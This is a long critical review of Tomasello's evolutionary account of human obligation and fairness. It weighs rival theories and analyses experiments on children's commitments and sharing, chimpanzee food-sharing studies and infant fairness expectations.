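Tomasello has varied the date of the first step. The 2016 book puts it "hundreds of thousands of years ago". The 2018 summary says foraging together became necessary 400,000 years ago, and its best guess for the species is *Homo heidelbergensis*. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, say the process began around 2 million years ago and was consolidated by about 400,000 years ago. The 2020 article gives no date for this step and calls the exact chronology unimportant. Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, give about 2 million years ago. The date of the second step has changed little, from 150,000 years ago in all the earlier versions to about 130,000 in the 2026 paper.

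The change may be smaller than it looks, because Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera had already dated the start of joint foraging to 2 million years ago, and Li and colleagues also describe early humans as beginning to forage together then. But Tomasello's argument needs a later date. Partner choice mattered as much as he claims only once people without partners starved, and the first humans to hunt or scavenge together could presumably still feed themselves alone when they had to. If the whole first step does belong 2 million years ago, it is also harder to credit the hunters with everything on the list, since they would have been among the earliest members of the genus and would have needed role ideals and joint commitments well over a million years before *Homo heidelbergensis*.

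### What bones and living foragers can show about motives

Tomasello says that his account doesn't depend on the details of fossils, only on two changes that almost everyone accepts: humans began to forage together in new ways, and later they began to live in large cultural groups. Archaeology can provide evidence about both. Butchered bones of large animals can suggest that several people obtained and ate the animals, and Li and colleagues cite genetic and archaeological evidence that populations were growing around the time of the second change.

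None of this shows what people felt as they divided a carcass. The bones could look the same whether the strongest ate first and left the rest, the hunter who held the meat let others take some because defending it wasn't worth a fight, or they all thought that each of them deserved a share.

Tomasello made a similar point against Kaufmann, a commentator who described chimpanzees that hunt in groups as having a shared goal and individual roles. Tomasello replied that plants and streams also play roles in an ecosystem, without understanding that they do. His own account requires early humans to have understood their roles, and archaeologists can't observe that understanding either.

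Tomasello cites Hill's observations that hunters in living forager groups give their partners weapons, clear trails for them, teach them better techniques and carry their children. This is good evidence that human hunting involves a lot of helping. But these hunters have language, norms and institutions, so on Tomasello's account they live long after both steps. Observing them can't show how partners treated each other before group norms existed.

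Some forager behavior also fits the first step badly. *Social interdependencies* (van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart, 2026) describes food sharing across the whole group as universal among human foragers, which presumably means that people eat meat from hunts they took no part in. In Tomasello's account, early hunters thought that only partners deserved a share. He can reply that, by the second step, the whole group counted as one collaboration, in which those who stayed behind did other work. That is reasonable, but it makes forager sharing evidence for the second step, and the first then needs other evidence.

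van Schaik and colleagues add that forager groups have long exchanged precious goods such as obsidian knives with other groups, and have had arrangements to share with them in famines. Tomasello's picture of outsiders as competitors, free riders or barbarians leaves little room for this. People can trade with outsiders without feeling that they owe them anything, but an arrangement to feed another group in a famine looks more like a commitment.

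### Babies before hunters

The anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes begin with babies rather than hunters. Other ape mothers look after their infants almost alone, whereas in human societies fathers, grandparents and others provide on average about half of the care after early infancy. A baby who could read the moods of several adults and win their attention would have done better than one who couldn't. Unlike the hunting story, this explains why human babies smile at people from a distance at about six weeks and share attention to objects from about nine months, years before they could help with a hunt.

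Tomasello and his colleagues first answered that children need time to develop the skills they will use as adults. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera later judged that answer inadequate because the skills appear so long before adulthood. They proposed instead that shared care and joint foraging evolved together. A mother with helpers could forage more productively, and the helpers shared the food. Skills that first won care for babies proved useful to adults, and skills that adults needed for foraging began to appear earlier in childhood. But they still held that winning care is too simple a task to have produced conventions, norms and institutions.

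The concession weakens part of Tomasello's claim about shared intentionality, which may have started with babies. It weakens his account of fairness less, because a baby who charms her grandmother can't change roles with her, and the two have no joint proceeds to divide.

It may matter more for the idea that partner choice taught people to care about others' opinions. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* argues that selection for youngsters who could ingratiate themselves with adults was already changing minds and emotions by 2 million years ago. When Tomasello dated obligatory foraging to 400,000 years ago, that selection clearly came first. With both dated to about 2 million years ago, the order is unclear. Nor can evidence that depending on others makes animals more cooperative settle the question. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* links greater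 interdependence to more tolerance and food sharing in these monkeys, and notes that the care theory and the foraging theory both rest on interdependence.

### Affection and social bonds

Other critics think that obligation grows out of affection in the family. Carpendale and Lewis wrote in their commentary that people's care for those close to them develops into obligation and later extends to others, and that people don't come to feel obligations by realising that others are their equals. In another commentary, Reddy and Wellman pointed out that a baby's scream is already coercive, since the mother would much rather carry on with what she was doing.

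Tomasello replied that nearly all mammal mothers look after their young, yet only humans have a full sense of obligation, so maternal care can't explain the difference. The same reasoning counts against hunting, since wolves and lions also hunt in groups. Both theories need a further change in human evolution, and his reply doesn't show that this change occurred in hunting rather than in care.

Tomasello has a better argument in his description of obligation as "another voice", which judges a person's other motives. A mother's affection may move her to get up at night, but on this view affection alone would not make her think that she must get up when she doesn't want to. Tomasello predicts that children of two or three would not think parents have special obligations, although Marshall, another commentator, reported that children of five and older do.

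Parents' obligations are awkward for Tomasello's account even if the prediction holds. A newborn has made no commitment and has no role in a hunt. On his account, her parents can owe her something only once the group has norms about parents, so between the two steps a mother who neglected her baby would have lacked affection but would not have violated an obligation. Many people would find it more natural to say that babies were among the first to whom anyone owed anything. In the conclusion to his response, Tomasello accepts that his account must connect obligation with earlier relationships such as those between parents and children.

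van Schaik and colleagues trace morality back to parental care in animals generally. What they call minimal morality is a motivation to help or cooperate, which humans feel as an "ought". Minimal normativity is having expectations of a partner and reacting when he doesn't meet them. A bird away from its nest must stay motivated to feed chicks that it can't see, and young animals throw tantrums when their mothers wean them sooner than they would like. On this theory, evolution later reused the same hormones and motives for bonds between mates and friends. In many primates, for example, an animal is more likely to come to another's aid if the other has just groomed it.

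Van Schaik and colleagues partly agree with Tomasello about humans. They think foragers' dependence on the whole group made group-wide norms necessary, and that language, which lets people state and negotiate norms, rests on shared intentionality. But they see the resulting norms as an extension of what other animals have.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an obligation. van Schaik and colleagues infer one from an animal's motivation to return a favour. Tomasello would also require the animal to accept that its partner could legitimately complain if it didn't return the favour. *Questioning origins* argues that deciding which emotions count as moral already involves ethical assumptions, and the same seems true of deciding what counts as an obligation. Evidence could still help show where human obligation comes from. If it is an extension of social bonds, it should be strongest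 between people who are already close. If it comes from acting together, strangers should feel it soon after they begin. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's participants thought that a stranger owed the driver notice after a few seconds of pushing. That favours Tomasello, though all the participants had grown up with norms about how to treat strangers.

### Groups before partners

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whose book *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) Li and colleagues cite, put more weight on competition between groups. In their theory of cultural group selection, groups hand down different customs, and the customs of more successful groups spread as those groups win conflicts, grow or attract imitators. People who readily learned and followed such customs then did better than those who didn't, so their dispositions spread too.

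Tomasello's second step also relies on competition between groups. Li and colleagues say that this competition favoured groups with loyal and coordinated members, and that useful practices can also spread because people copy success, without a particular genetic change. They add that individuals were under pressure too, because anyone rejected by their group was unlikely to survive. So cultural group selection is mainly a rival to the first step. If growing up among enforced norms is enough to make people feel obliged, their ancestors need not have learned the feeling from hunting partners. Tomasello doesn't discuss this possibility in his response to the commentaries.

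He could reply that success in competition doesn't explain why anyone finds a norm legitimate. A tribe whose members obey a brutal chief only out of fear may win as many wars as one that shares its food fairly. But a defender of group selection can say that people who accept norms willingly need less policing, which would help their group. Neither reply establishes whether the sense that norms are legitimate began between partners or in groups.

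Li and colleagues suggest following the same children over several years to see whether their abilities as group members grow out of their abilities as partners. This would be indirect evidence of the order in which these abilities evolved, since children need not develop them in the same order. It may also be hard to get, because Li and colleagues' review reports that children understand both joint commitments and social norms by age three.

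## Experiments with children on keeping and breaking commitments

Children playing together look much like children playing side by side while a game is going well, so psychologists disrupt the game. A partner stops, cheats or walks off, or an adult tempts the child away. The researchers then compare children who had agreed to play with the partner with those who had only played beside her. If such agreements matter to three-year-olds, the two groups should behave differently.

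### Standing by a partner

Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, tested 36 three-year-olds in a German city, each paired with a puppet that an adult operated. The puppet asked half the children, "Will you play with me?", and once the child agreed, the two worked on one puzzle together. With the other half, the experimenter announced that each player would use their own toy, and the child and the puppet did identical puzzles separately.

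After three rounds they ran short of blocks. The puppet set off towards more blocks in a corner of the room, and nearly all the children went too. Halfway there her cap fell off, and she spent 15 seconds putting it back on. Twelve of the 18 children who had been playing with her waited or helped, compared with three of the 15 who had been playing separately and had set off too. Nobody had asked the children to walk with the puppet, so those who waited seem to have treated the trip as part of what they were doing together.

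The puppet then knocked over a puzzle. Eight of the 18 children who were her partners began repairing it before the experimenter turned round, and none of the other children did. But the fallen puzzle was the partners' own work, while the other children's puzzles were still intact, so the result may show only that children look after their own puzzles.

Before the reward, the players had to tidy up. The puppet put one block away, dropped another, said it was no fun and stopped. Among her partners, 78% put away all the blocks, including hers, compared with 50% of the other children. With so few children, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In a second experiment with 36 more children, the figures were 94% and 67%. Across both experiments they were 86% and 58%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

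The children were no more willing to cover up for the puppet when she was their partner. At one point she took the last two puzzle pieces while the experimenter was looking away, and the experimenter then asked what had happened. In each group, 28% of the children told on her. In the second experiment, the puppet was across the room drinking juice with her back turned, and 28% of her partners told on her, compared with 39% of the other children, a difference that chance could explain. Tomasello nevertheless lists refraining from tattling in 2020 among the things children do more often for a partner after a joint commitment. The data don't support this claim, which also appears in the 2013 paper's own closing summary. Most children in both groups kept quiet, so a commitment could do little to reduce tattling. They may have kept quiet because the cheating had helped them too or because they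 already disapproved of telling tales.

Children also keep working for a partner after getting their own reward. In an experiment that Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello published in 2012, two three-year-olds worked together, and one of them could reach a reward first, seemingly by accident. That child tended to keep working until the partner had a reward too. Children did this much less often for a child who also lacked a reward but hadn't been working with them. Pity for the child without a reward would be the same in both situations, so it can't explain the difference. Tomasello acknowledges that working together may simply make children more eager to help.

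Helping a partner means giving up more when there is something better to do. Kachel and Tomasello (2019), in *3- and 5-year-old children's adherence to explicit and implicit joint commitments*, had 96 pairs of three- or five-year-olds play a game and offered one child in each pair a reward of her own for dropping out. The children were most likely to resist this bribe if they had explicitly agreed to play together. Children who had made no agreement but depended on each other to succeed also resisted it to some extent. This would fit the graded sense of commitment that Michael and colleagues describe.

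### Leaving and being left

Tomasello thinks perhaps the strongest evidence comes from how children break a commitment. In an experiment that Gräfenhain and three other psychologists published in 2009, an adult suggested a game to a child, who accepted, and a more exciting game then drew the child away. Most three-year-olds acknowledged that they were leaving, while two-year-olds did not. Some of the three-year-olds asked, "I'll go over there now, OK?", and others apologised, announced that they were going, or hesitated and looked anxiously at the adult first. Tomasello writes that children who had been playing with the adult without any agreement did none of these things, but Li and colleagues, including Tomasello, claim only that three-year-olds are more likely to acknowledge leaving after making a commitment.

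The child who says "OK?" is asking for permission, while the one who says that he is going only gives notice. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's adults thought permission unnecessary on a casual walk. In *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) studied how 144 children reacted when a partner left them. Each child agreed to play with a puppet, which later asked to stop and got the child's consent, told the child that she was stopping, or simply left. Children protested least when they had given their consent. Being told also reduced their protests, but by less.

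Gilbert would expect this order, since she thinks partners can end a commitment only together. But a child who has just said yes has little reason to protest, whatever he understands about commitments. Surprisingly, Kachel and colleagues also found that three-year-olds protested more than five-year-olds and waited longer for the puppet to come back, so protest can't be a simple measure of how well a child understands obligations. Older children may mind less about losing a puppet.

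An earlier experiment, *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role* (Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello, 2017), varied the reason why a partner stopped doing her part, with about 24 children for each reason. When she defected, the children protested and later told on her. When she didn't seem to know how to play, they taught her, and when the apparatus broke, they blamed it. To a defector, they said things like "One must pull on the rope," which applies to anyone in that position, rather than complaining that they disliked what she was doing. Tomasello takes this as evidence that three-year-olds already have role ideals.

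Children may not need an explicit agreement to take leave either. According to Li and colleagues, Vasil and Tomasello found that three-year-olds took leave more often when the experimenters described an activity as something "we" were doing than when they described it as something "you" and "I" were each doing separately. This may suggest that young children need very little to feel part of a "we", but the word could also have made the adults seem friendlier.

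Tomasello says that a child who lets a partner down may feel guilty as well as apologise. He cites an experiment by Vaish and colleagues (2016), in which three-year-olds ruined something their play partner had made, partly by accident, and then went to a lot of trouble to put it right. This is good evidence that young children take responsibility for damage, but weaker evidence about joint commitments. The children hadn't abandoned anything they had agreed to do with their partner, and people also feel guilty about damaging strangers' property.

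### A good reason to leave, and nobody watching

If children understand what partners owe each other, they should sometimes let a partner go. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a preregistered study of 60 three-year-olds at the University of Warwick. A child and a puppet had to push tubes through a box together to get stickers, and the experimenter left the room. When they were on the last tube, a second puppet came to the door. He either invited the puppet partner to play with colourful balls next door or needed her help putting a plaster on his finger. The partner told the child why she was wanted and asked, "What shall I do?"

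Across both versions, children objected to their partner leaving in 52% of cases and released her in 32%, for example by telling her to go and help. Her reason for leaving made no detectable difference. Bonalumi and colleagues had also tested how well each child could give reasons for a choice. They expected better reasoners to be quicker to release a partner who was needed elsewhere, but those children were slower. The researchers speculate that children who argue well may be used to getting their way.

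Three-year-olds may understand commitments but think that nothing can override them. The two reasons may also have been too similar, since needing a plaster is not very urgent and a three-year-old might think a room full of balls is a good reason to leave. But the result also fits the explanation that children objected out of self-interest, because they couldn't get the last sticker on their own.

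Three-year-olds do take some reasons into account. In an experiment that Bonalumi and colleagues discuss, Li, Tucker and Tomasello found that children of three and five thought it less wrong to break a promise to help someone else. But a good reason didn't change how much the children liked the person who broke the promise or whether they told on her. The experiment also included a selfish excuse, which Bonalumi and colleagues suggest may have struck the children as more irrelevant than selfish.

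Winter and Tomasello (2024), in *From what I want to do to what we decided to do*, tested whether children keep an agreement when nobody is watching. They asked 160 children aged three or five how they would like to play a game, then introduced them to other children who wanted to play it differently. The experimenter either got the child to agree to play it the others' way or shrugged and moved on. She then left the child to play alone. Five-year-olds kept the agreement, but three-year-olds did not.

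As Winter and Tomasello point out, the children who made a commitment in the earlier experiments were also working with a partner whose success depended on them. Three-year-olds may feel bound by an agreement only when such a partner is with them. Tomasello's view that obligation begins in collaboration would lead one to expect this. It fits less well with the view that three-year-olds make commitments of Gilbert's kind, in which agreeing should be enough to bind them. But the evidence is mixed. Bonalumi and colleagues describe another experiment, by Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello, in which three-year-olds kept their own promises as well as five-year-olds did, even when they had a moral reason to break them.

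### Liking, obedience and good manners

Tomasello argues that extra sympathy for a partner can't explain all of this behaviour. It might make a child stay, wait or turn down a bribe, but it wouldn't make her apologise for leaving or tell a defector what one must do. He also asks why "simply agreeing" to do something together should have such varied effects unless it creates a sense of responsibility.

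However, the children in the puzzle experiment had done more than agree. After a child said yes, the puppet took turns with her, discussed where the pieces should go and said, "We did a good job!" at the end of each round. The puppet ignored the other children and said, "I did a good job!" Three rounds of this could make a child fonder of one puppet than the other. Gräfenhain and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of playing together. They mention an earlier experiment in which a single agreement seemed to be enough even though the players then played separately, which is harder to explain by affection.

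The tattling results slightly support Tomasello here, although they don't fit his list. If the partners had simply grown fonder of the puppet, we might expect them to have protected her more than the other children did, and they did not. But Li and colleagues also cite studies in which young children cheated at games to benefit a partner or someone who had earlier been good to them. Some loyalty to partners may therefore be gratitude or affection.

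The two experiments by Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello control best for liking. All the children had made the same kind of commitment before their partner failed or left, so they had no reason to like her more in one condition than in another. The differences in their protests must therefore come from how she failed or left.

A child who keeps an agreement may also only be doing what an adult told her to do. In many of these experiments an adult proposed the joint activity, and a three-year-old who turns down a bribe may think she isn't allowed to stop. In the puzzle experiment a puppet invited the children, but the experimenter told the other children to play on their own toys, so both the children who waited and those who walked past the puppet may have been following instructions. The children who resisted bribes without any explicit agreement are better evidence against obedience. So are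 the children in Bonalumi and colleagues' experiment, who were alone with the puppets and had heard no adult talk about "we" or what anyone should do. Some of them still told their partner that she should stay. But the experiment had no comparison group of children who hadn't played with the partner, so it can't show that playing together was the reason. In Winter and Tomasello's experiment, the three-year-olds went back to doing what they wanted when the experimenter left the room, as they might if they had only been obeying.

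Even a child who says "One must pull on the rope" might mean only that this is how the grown-up showed them to play. Young children correct people who break the rules of a game, and a child can enforce a rule without thinking that anyone owes him anything. To show a directed obligation, researchers would need evidence that the child thinks he himself has been wronged. For example, he might object more to a partner who deserts him than to one who deserts another child, or act as if it is up to him to release his partner from the commitment. The children who told the puppet to go and help may have been releasing her, but she had asked for their advice, so they may only have been giving it.

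Good manners are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Parents teach children to say sorry and to ask before leaving, and 86% and 97% of the children in Gräfenhain and colleagues' two samples went to day care, where they presumably practiced this often. The 2009 experiment counts against the idea that children had learned only to say something whenever they left anyone, since they should then have done so equally with and without an agreement. But they may have learned a narrower rule about leaving someone who has invited them to play. A puppet who walks off without a word is also ruder than one who asks first, which could account for some of the extra protest. Still, a rule of manners that applies only when people have agreed to do something together is already close to a rule about commitments. Children might learn what to say first and only later feel that they owe it to the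 other person.

A child who only wants the game to continue would behave much like one who feels wronged. She would urge on a partner who won't play and teach one who can't, but do neither if the machine broke. Tomasello points out that even 18-month-olds beckon and encourage a partner who has stopped, including when they don't need him to reach the goal. That shows they want more than the prize, but a child can want a partner's company without having a claim to it. Telling on the defector afterwards is better evidence of a grievance, unless the child hoped an adult would bring the defector back.

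### Small samples and shared laboratories

Gräfenhain and colleagues had 18 children in each group, so one child can change a percentage by more than five points. In their first experiment, 72% of the puppet's partners put the tidied blocks into both players' containers, as if to give her some of the credit, compared with 35% of the other children. In the second experiment, the figures were 50% and 44%. They acknowledge that their samples may have been too small to detect some real differences. The bribe experiment was larger, but only one child in each pair received an offer. If Kachel and Tomasello divided the pairs evenly between two ages and three levels of commitment, each comparison is between groups of 16.

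Tomasello worked on nearly all the experiments described here, and they share many methods, including puppets, brief games and temptations that an adult sets up. The Warwick experiment came from another laboratory, although Siposova had worked with Tomasello before. It used a new game and asked a new question, so it doesn't test whether the earlier results can be replicated. Almost all the children in it were White, and Bonalumi and colleagues ask whether children in other cultures would have the same expectations of a partner.

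The best-supported finding is that three-year-olds treat someone they have played with differently from someone they have played beside. It is much less certain how much of this difference comes from agreeing to play together. An experiment could test this by having some children agree to play together and then play separately, while others play together without agreeing to anything, with no adult in the room. If the difference comes entirely from children liking their partners, the agreement should have no effect once the children have played together equally happily. Tomasello's theory predicts that the agreement would still make them more likely to apologise for leaving and to object when a partner leaves without saying anything.

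## Experiments with children on sharing and fairness

A child can keep playing with her partner until a game ends and still want most of the prizes. When an adult gives three- and four-year-olds unearned sweets or toys to divide with another child, they tend to keep the majority, and most children don't divide such windfalls equally until they are between five and seven. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) tested whether younger children would share more equally if they had to work together first. Their experiments are the main evidence that collaboration makes children care about equal shares. The researchers used a board much like the one in Tomasello's example, with marbles instead of sweets.

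### Three marbles and one

The first study tested 48 children aged two or three, in pairs. Each pair faced a long box with a rope coming out at each end, and had already learned that the board inside would move only if both of them pulled. Two marbles lay at each end of the board. As it slid forward, one marble rolled across, so one child could reach three and the other only one. At another point in the session, the same pair found the board already at the front, with the marbles divided three to one. Children with three marbles handed one over more often when the pair had pulled the board than when it was already at the front. According to National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, two-year-olds shared about half the time after pulling, and three-year-olds about 70% of the time.

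In the first study, the lucky child might only have been returning a marble that she thought belonged to her partner, since it had started at her partner's end. The four marbles therefore started in a bunch in the second study, with 144 children. Some pairs pulled together, some found the marbles waiting for them, and some worked in parallel, with each child pulling a separate rope to bring down her own marbles. Three-year-olds shared more often after pulling together than in either of the other situations. Two-year-olds showed no clear difference between the situations, so their sharing in the first study may have depended on whose marble they thought it was.

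The third study addressed the possibility that children share to keep a partner for the next round. The three-year-olds played only once, and the researchers tested only those who understood that these were the last marbles. Nine of the 12 pairs who pulled together ended up with two marbles each, compared with three of the 12 pairs who worked in parallel. The sample is small, but this was the second time that three-year-olds had shared more after joint work than after parallel work. Effort alone can't explain the difference, because the children who worked in parallel also pulled, and pity can't explain it either, because the unlucky child had one marble in every condition.

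These results support only part of Tomasello's explanation, which relies on partners needing each other and on their roles being interchangeable. The children who worked in parallel had identical jobs and could easily have swapped places, but they didn't need each other, and most of those pairs didn't share equally. The partners who pulled together also had identical jobs, so the experiment can't show whether children share more equally when they understand that two different roles, such as chasing and spearing, are interchangeable.

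A simpler explanation is that three-year-olds think things belong to whoever got them. A child who has brought down three marbles with her own rope may regard all three as hers, but when two children have moved the marbles together, neither can claim them alone. In a doctoral thesis, Corbit (2018) found that working together made children share more in general, but made them share more equally only when they were dividing what they had earned together. Fondness for a partner could explain the general increase, but not why the source of the goods mattered. A rule about ownership could explain that, though it wouldn't explain why joint owners should get half each. Tomasello argues that they split things equally because they respect each other as equals, although two each is also the most obvious way to divide four marbles.

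### Chimpanzees and grapes

Hamann and colleagues gave 12 chimpanzees a similar problem, pairing each with two different partners. The two animals sat in adjacent rooms and pulled a board that carried grapes. One grape dropped onto a see-saw, leaving the lucky chimpanzee with two and its partner with one. In the first version, either animal could tip the see-saw to get the fallen grape. The unlucky one took it in 63% of trials, usually almost at once. The lucky one took it in the rest, and never tipped the see-saw towards its partner. In the second version, only the lucky chimpanzee could work the see-saw, and it took the grape in 98% of trials. In the third, the lucky chimpanzee could not take the grape but could send it to its partner, which it did in 17% of trials. Sharing did not depend, in any version, on whether the animals had pulled the board together or found the food already in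 place.

Chimpanzees rarely hand over food, so a slight preference for rewarding a partner might not have shown up in the first two versions. The third is a better test, because the lucky animal gave up nothing by sharing. But there were only 12 animals, and the experimenters chose the pairs. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* argues that the choice of pairs matters, because chimpanzees beg mainly from animals they are already close to, and so get food mainly from them.

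The primatologist John Mitani raised a different doubt in National Geographic. The chimpanzees got grapes, which they like, while the children got marbles, and he wasn't sure that two- and three-year-olds value marbles. Hamann replied that the children were eager to keep the marbles whenever they hadn't worked together. She also pointed to an experiment in which children shared food just as readily.

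### Dividing a common pile

Warneken, Lohse and colleagues (2011), in *Young Children Share the Spoils After Collaboration*, had 32 pairs of three-year-olds pull in a board with four gummy bears or four stickers on it while the adults waited outside the room. In half the trials, all four prizes came within reach at a single window, so one child could easily have taken everything. Across all successful trials, the children divided the prizes equally 70% of the time. At the single window, one child usually took two and left the others. They shared gummy bears equally more often than stickers, which counts against Mitani's doubt. In a second experiment, 48 other three-year-olds again mostly shared equally, and it made no difference whether the prizes were food or how much children of that age liked them.

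All of these children had collaborated, so the experiments can't show that collaboration made them share. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the partner's presence may have helped, since three-year-olds find it hard to imagine what an absent child wants. In line with this, Gräfenhain and colleagues found that playing together made no difference to how children divided stickers with a puppet who was out of the room. But the partner's presence isn't enough, since the children in Hamann and colleagues' study were together in every condition and shared less when they hadn't collaborated. *Non-Egalitarian Allocations among Preschool Peers in a Face-to-Face Bargaining Task* describes an older experiment in which one child aged three to five received ten pieces of food and another received one. The children with ten gave away one and a half pieces on average, mostly when the other child prompted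 them. In the paper's own experiments, preschoolers who had to settle the division before doing the work often accepted an unequal one, which suggests that collaboration has limits too.

Children also take account of who did the work. Melis and colleagues (2013) compared how three-year-olds treated partners and free riders, who wanted a share of the prizes without having helped. In *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) say that children exclude free riders altogether, while in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*, Tomasello (2023) says only that they reward collaborators more. Hamann and colleagues had thought that children of this age couldn't weigh how much each partner contributed. A year later, Kanngiesser and Warneken showed in *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others* that three-year-olds can do this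 to some extent, even when their own share is at stake. Children may therefore think equal shares are right when partners have done equal work. That would support Tomasello's account, in which hunters needed to believe that people deserve food for taking part in getting it.

### Equality or generosity

A child with three marbles who gives one to a partner with one makes their shares equal, but her motive may be kindness rather than fairness. Corbit, McAuliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Children’s collaboration induces fairness rather than generosity*, separated these motives with a game in which a child sees how many sweets she and another child would get, then accepts the offer or refuses it so that neither gets any. If she refuses offers that would give her less than the other child, psychologists call this disadvantageous inequity aversion. If she refuses offers that would give her more,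 they call it advantageous inequity aversion. Generosity can't explain either, because a refusal always deprives the other child of sweets.

The children were four to ten years old in rural Canada and seven to thirteen in rural India, and they earned the sweets either together or in parallel. Working together did not make them more willing to let their partner have the larger share, as would be expected if it had made them generous. After working together, older children in both places refused to take more than their partner, even though refusing meant getting nothing. They did not do this after working in parallel.

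Engelmann and Tomasello cite this result to rule out generosity in three-year-olds, but that experiment included no three-year-olds. They have more direct evidence from other experiments, in which three-year-olds who had collaborated often gave some away when they had more than their partner, but also asked for more when they had less, which generosity doesn't explain.

Refusing an advantage may not require self-control. Corbit (2024), in *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity*, tested 158 pairs of Canadian children aged four to ten. Each offer gave both children one sweet, or gave one child four and the other one. The children hadn't worked for the sweets. Some had to decide as fast as they could, and others had to wait ten seconds. In both groups, children began to refuse the larger share at about six. Refusals then became more common with age, and increased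 more among the children who decided quickly. Time pressure had no detectable effect on how often children refused the smaller share.

So older children seem able to refuse extra sweets without taking time to talk themselves out of keeping them. However, Corbit also describes an experiment in which children aged four to six rarely chose an equal division over a selfish one, and took longer when they did. Quick refusals are compatible with Tomasello's view of obligation, because a person can feel a demand without working anything out. But we would also expect quick refusals from children who just dislike seeing unequal piles.

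### Equal respect or equal amounts

Engelmann and Tomasello think that a child objects to getting less mainly because it means that someone has treated her as less than an equal. A child who only wanted equal amounts should be content with any equal division and unhappy with any unequal one. But a child who wants equal respect should accept a smaller share if the method of dividing treated her as an equal, and she might resent an equal division if her partner got it by grabbing.

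The best evidence for their view comes from experiments on fair procedures. Grocke and colleagues (2015) and Shaw and Olson (2014) spun a wheel to decide who got more. From the age of five, children accepted the smaller share if the wheel gave everyone the same chance. If the wheel favoured one player, they overrode the result and made the shares equal. They also preferred a fair wheel to an equal division that meant throwing a prize away. In a later experiment by Grocke and colleagues (2018), a child and two puppets had to divide some prizes, and the puppets always left the child with less. Children were more likely to be satisfied if the puppets had given them a say.

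A simple preference for equal amounts can't explain these results, but they don't establish that children want respect. A child who cared only about avoiding favouritism, as Shaw and Olson suggest, would also approve of an unbiased wheel. Engelmann and Tomasello reply that this doesn't explain why having a say matters. But joint commitment could explain it. A child who has taken part in a decision may feel bound by the result whether or not she feels respected, much as Winter and Tomasello's five-year-olds kept to what they had agreed. The children who accepted fair procedures were also about two years older than those who shared marbles, so this acceptance may be a separate and later development.

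Engelmann and Tomasello also cite an experiment by Vogelsang and Tomasello (2016) with three- and five-year-olds. In one version, a partner with ten items gave the child five. In the other, the child started with the ten items and the partner took five. Both ended up with five in each version, but children were more generous in return to a partner who had given. Engelmann and Tomasello conclude that the children cared about the meaning of the act. But the children in the second version had also just lost half their items, which alone could have made them less generous.

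They find further support in the way children protest. A child who gets too little will often say so, like the child in Tomasello's example, and the greedy partner then almost always evens out the shares. Children don't protest when a partner takes exactly half, which suggests that they aren't just demanding as much as they can get. But protests are rare, at least in Warneken and colleagues' first experiment, where a child protested aloud in only 11 of 138 trials. Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) studied protest directly, and the children in their experiment mostly objected by saying what the person dividing the prizes should do. They did this both when they got too little themselves and when someone else did. This is good evidence that they were applying a standard, but weaker evidence that they felt slighted, since a slight ought to matter most to the person who suffers it.

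Engelmann and Tomasello make some predictions that would test their view more directly. If adults treat a child politely, even in an unrelated activity, she should be less likely to protest at getting a smaller share. If other people are watching, she should be more likely to refuse it. If nobody else knows she got less, not even the person who made the division, she should hardly ever refuse it, whereas a child who dislikes unequal amounts would mind just as much in private.

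In a reply with the same title as the article it answers, *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, Surian and Margoni (2020) objected that it isn't clear whether or how young children represent respect. They added that people also respect those above them, without expecting to be treated as equals. Without test results on how children represent respect, the term is close to being just a new name for what they accept and refuse. The wheel experiments do fit the more modest conclusion that Tomasello's premises support, that nobody should take more without a reason that would hold for anyone.

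### What infants expect

Engelmann and Tomasello say that three-year-olds object to both getting less and getting more than another child only when the two have collaborated. Surian and Margoni answer that babies in their first year already expect equal division, well before they can collaborate with other children.

Researchers test whether babies expect equal divisions by measuring how long they look at different outcomes. In a typical experiment, a baby watches someone hand out items to two recipients, sometimes equally and sometimes not. Babies often look longer at events that surprise them, so if they look longer at the unequal division, researchers infer that they expected an equal one. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes an experiment in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both of two items than when each puppet received one. *Social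 Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* (Meristo, Szepanski and Strid, 2025) lists similar findings for infants as young as four months.

In one experiment, 54 Swedish 18-month-olds watched a cartoon mouse carry four bananas to two monkeys behind a fence. When the fence came down, the toddlers saw two outcomes side by side, an equal one with two bananas for each monkey and an unequal one with three for one monkey and one for the other. Thirty-five toddlers looked longer at the unequal outcome and 19 at the equal one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 25.

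Researchers have found this pattern at many ages, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but they have often changed the procedure instead of repeating it exactly. Meristo and colleagues used new characters and showed both outcomes at once, whereas one of the experiments they built on showed them one after the other. The unequal picture also had the fullest plate, and a toddler might look longer at three bananas than at two. That can't explain every result obtained with the method, since Samburu infants in Kenya looked longer at equal division in an earlier comparison.

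It is also unclear what a long look means. In another experiment that Meristo and colleagues describe, ten-month-olds looked longer when a character hit or took a toy from someone who had shared unfairly than when the victim had shared fairly. The researchers concluded that the infants expected unfair characters to be punished. Long looks are therefore treated as surprise in one experiment and as a sign of expectation in another, a problem that Meristo and colleagues acknowledge. If a difference in either direction can support the view that infants understand fairness, the experiments are a weaker test of it.

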